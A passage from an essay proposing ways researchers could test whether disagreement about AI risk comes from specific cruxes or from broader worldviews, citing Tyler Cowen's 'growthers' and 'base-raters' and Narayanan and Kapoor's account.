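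If a large gap remained, researchers could look for missing cruxes before attributing it to worldviews. Each person could fill in the other's tree of questions, which would show whether the two differ on how likely the events are, how much each event matters, or which events tend to happen together. A gap that remained after several rounds of this would be much better evidence for the worldview hypothesis than one that remained after a list of questions about 2030.

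Researchers could survey people with every level of concern about AI on subjects far from it, to test whether their answers to unrelated questions lean the same way. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus, from "base-raters", who doubted that such an unusual disaster would happen. If the people who expect AI to change the world quickly also expect other steep trends to continue, their view of AI probably comes partly from a general habit of extrapolating. Questions about trends over the next year would also show which habit gives better forecasts, at least over short periods.

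Researchers could learn more about which is right by following people who change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests that someone who gives up one part of a worldview will soon give up much of the rest. If cruxes instead matter separately, a person who becomes convinced that alignment is hard should raise their estimate of the risk without changing their views on how fast companies adopt AI.
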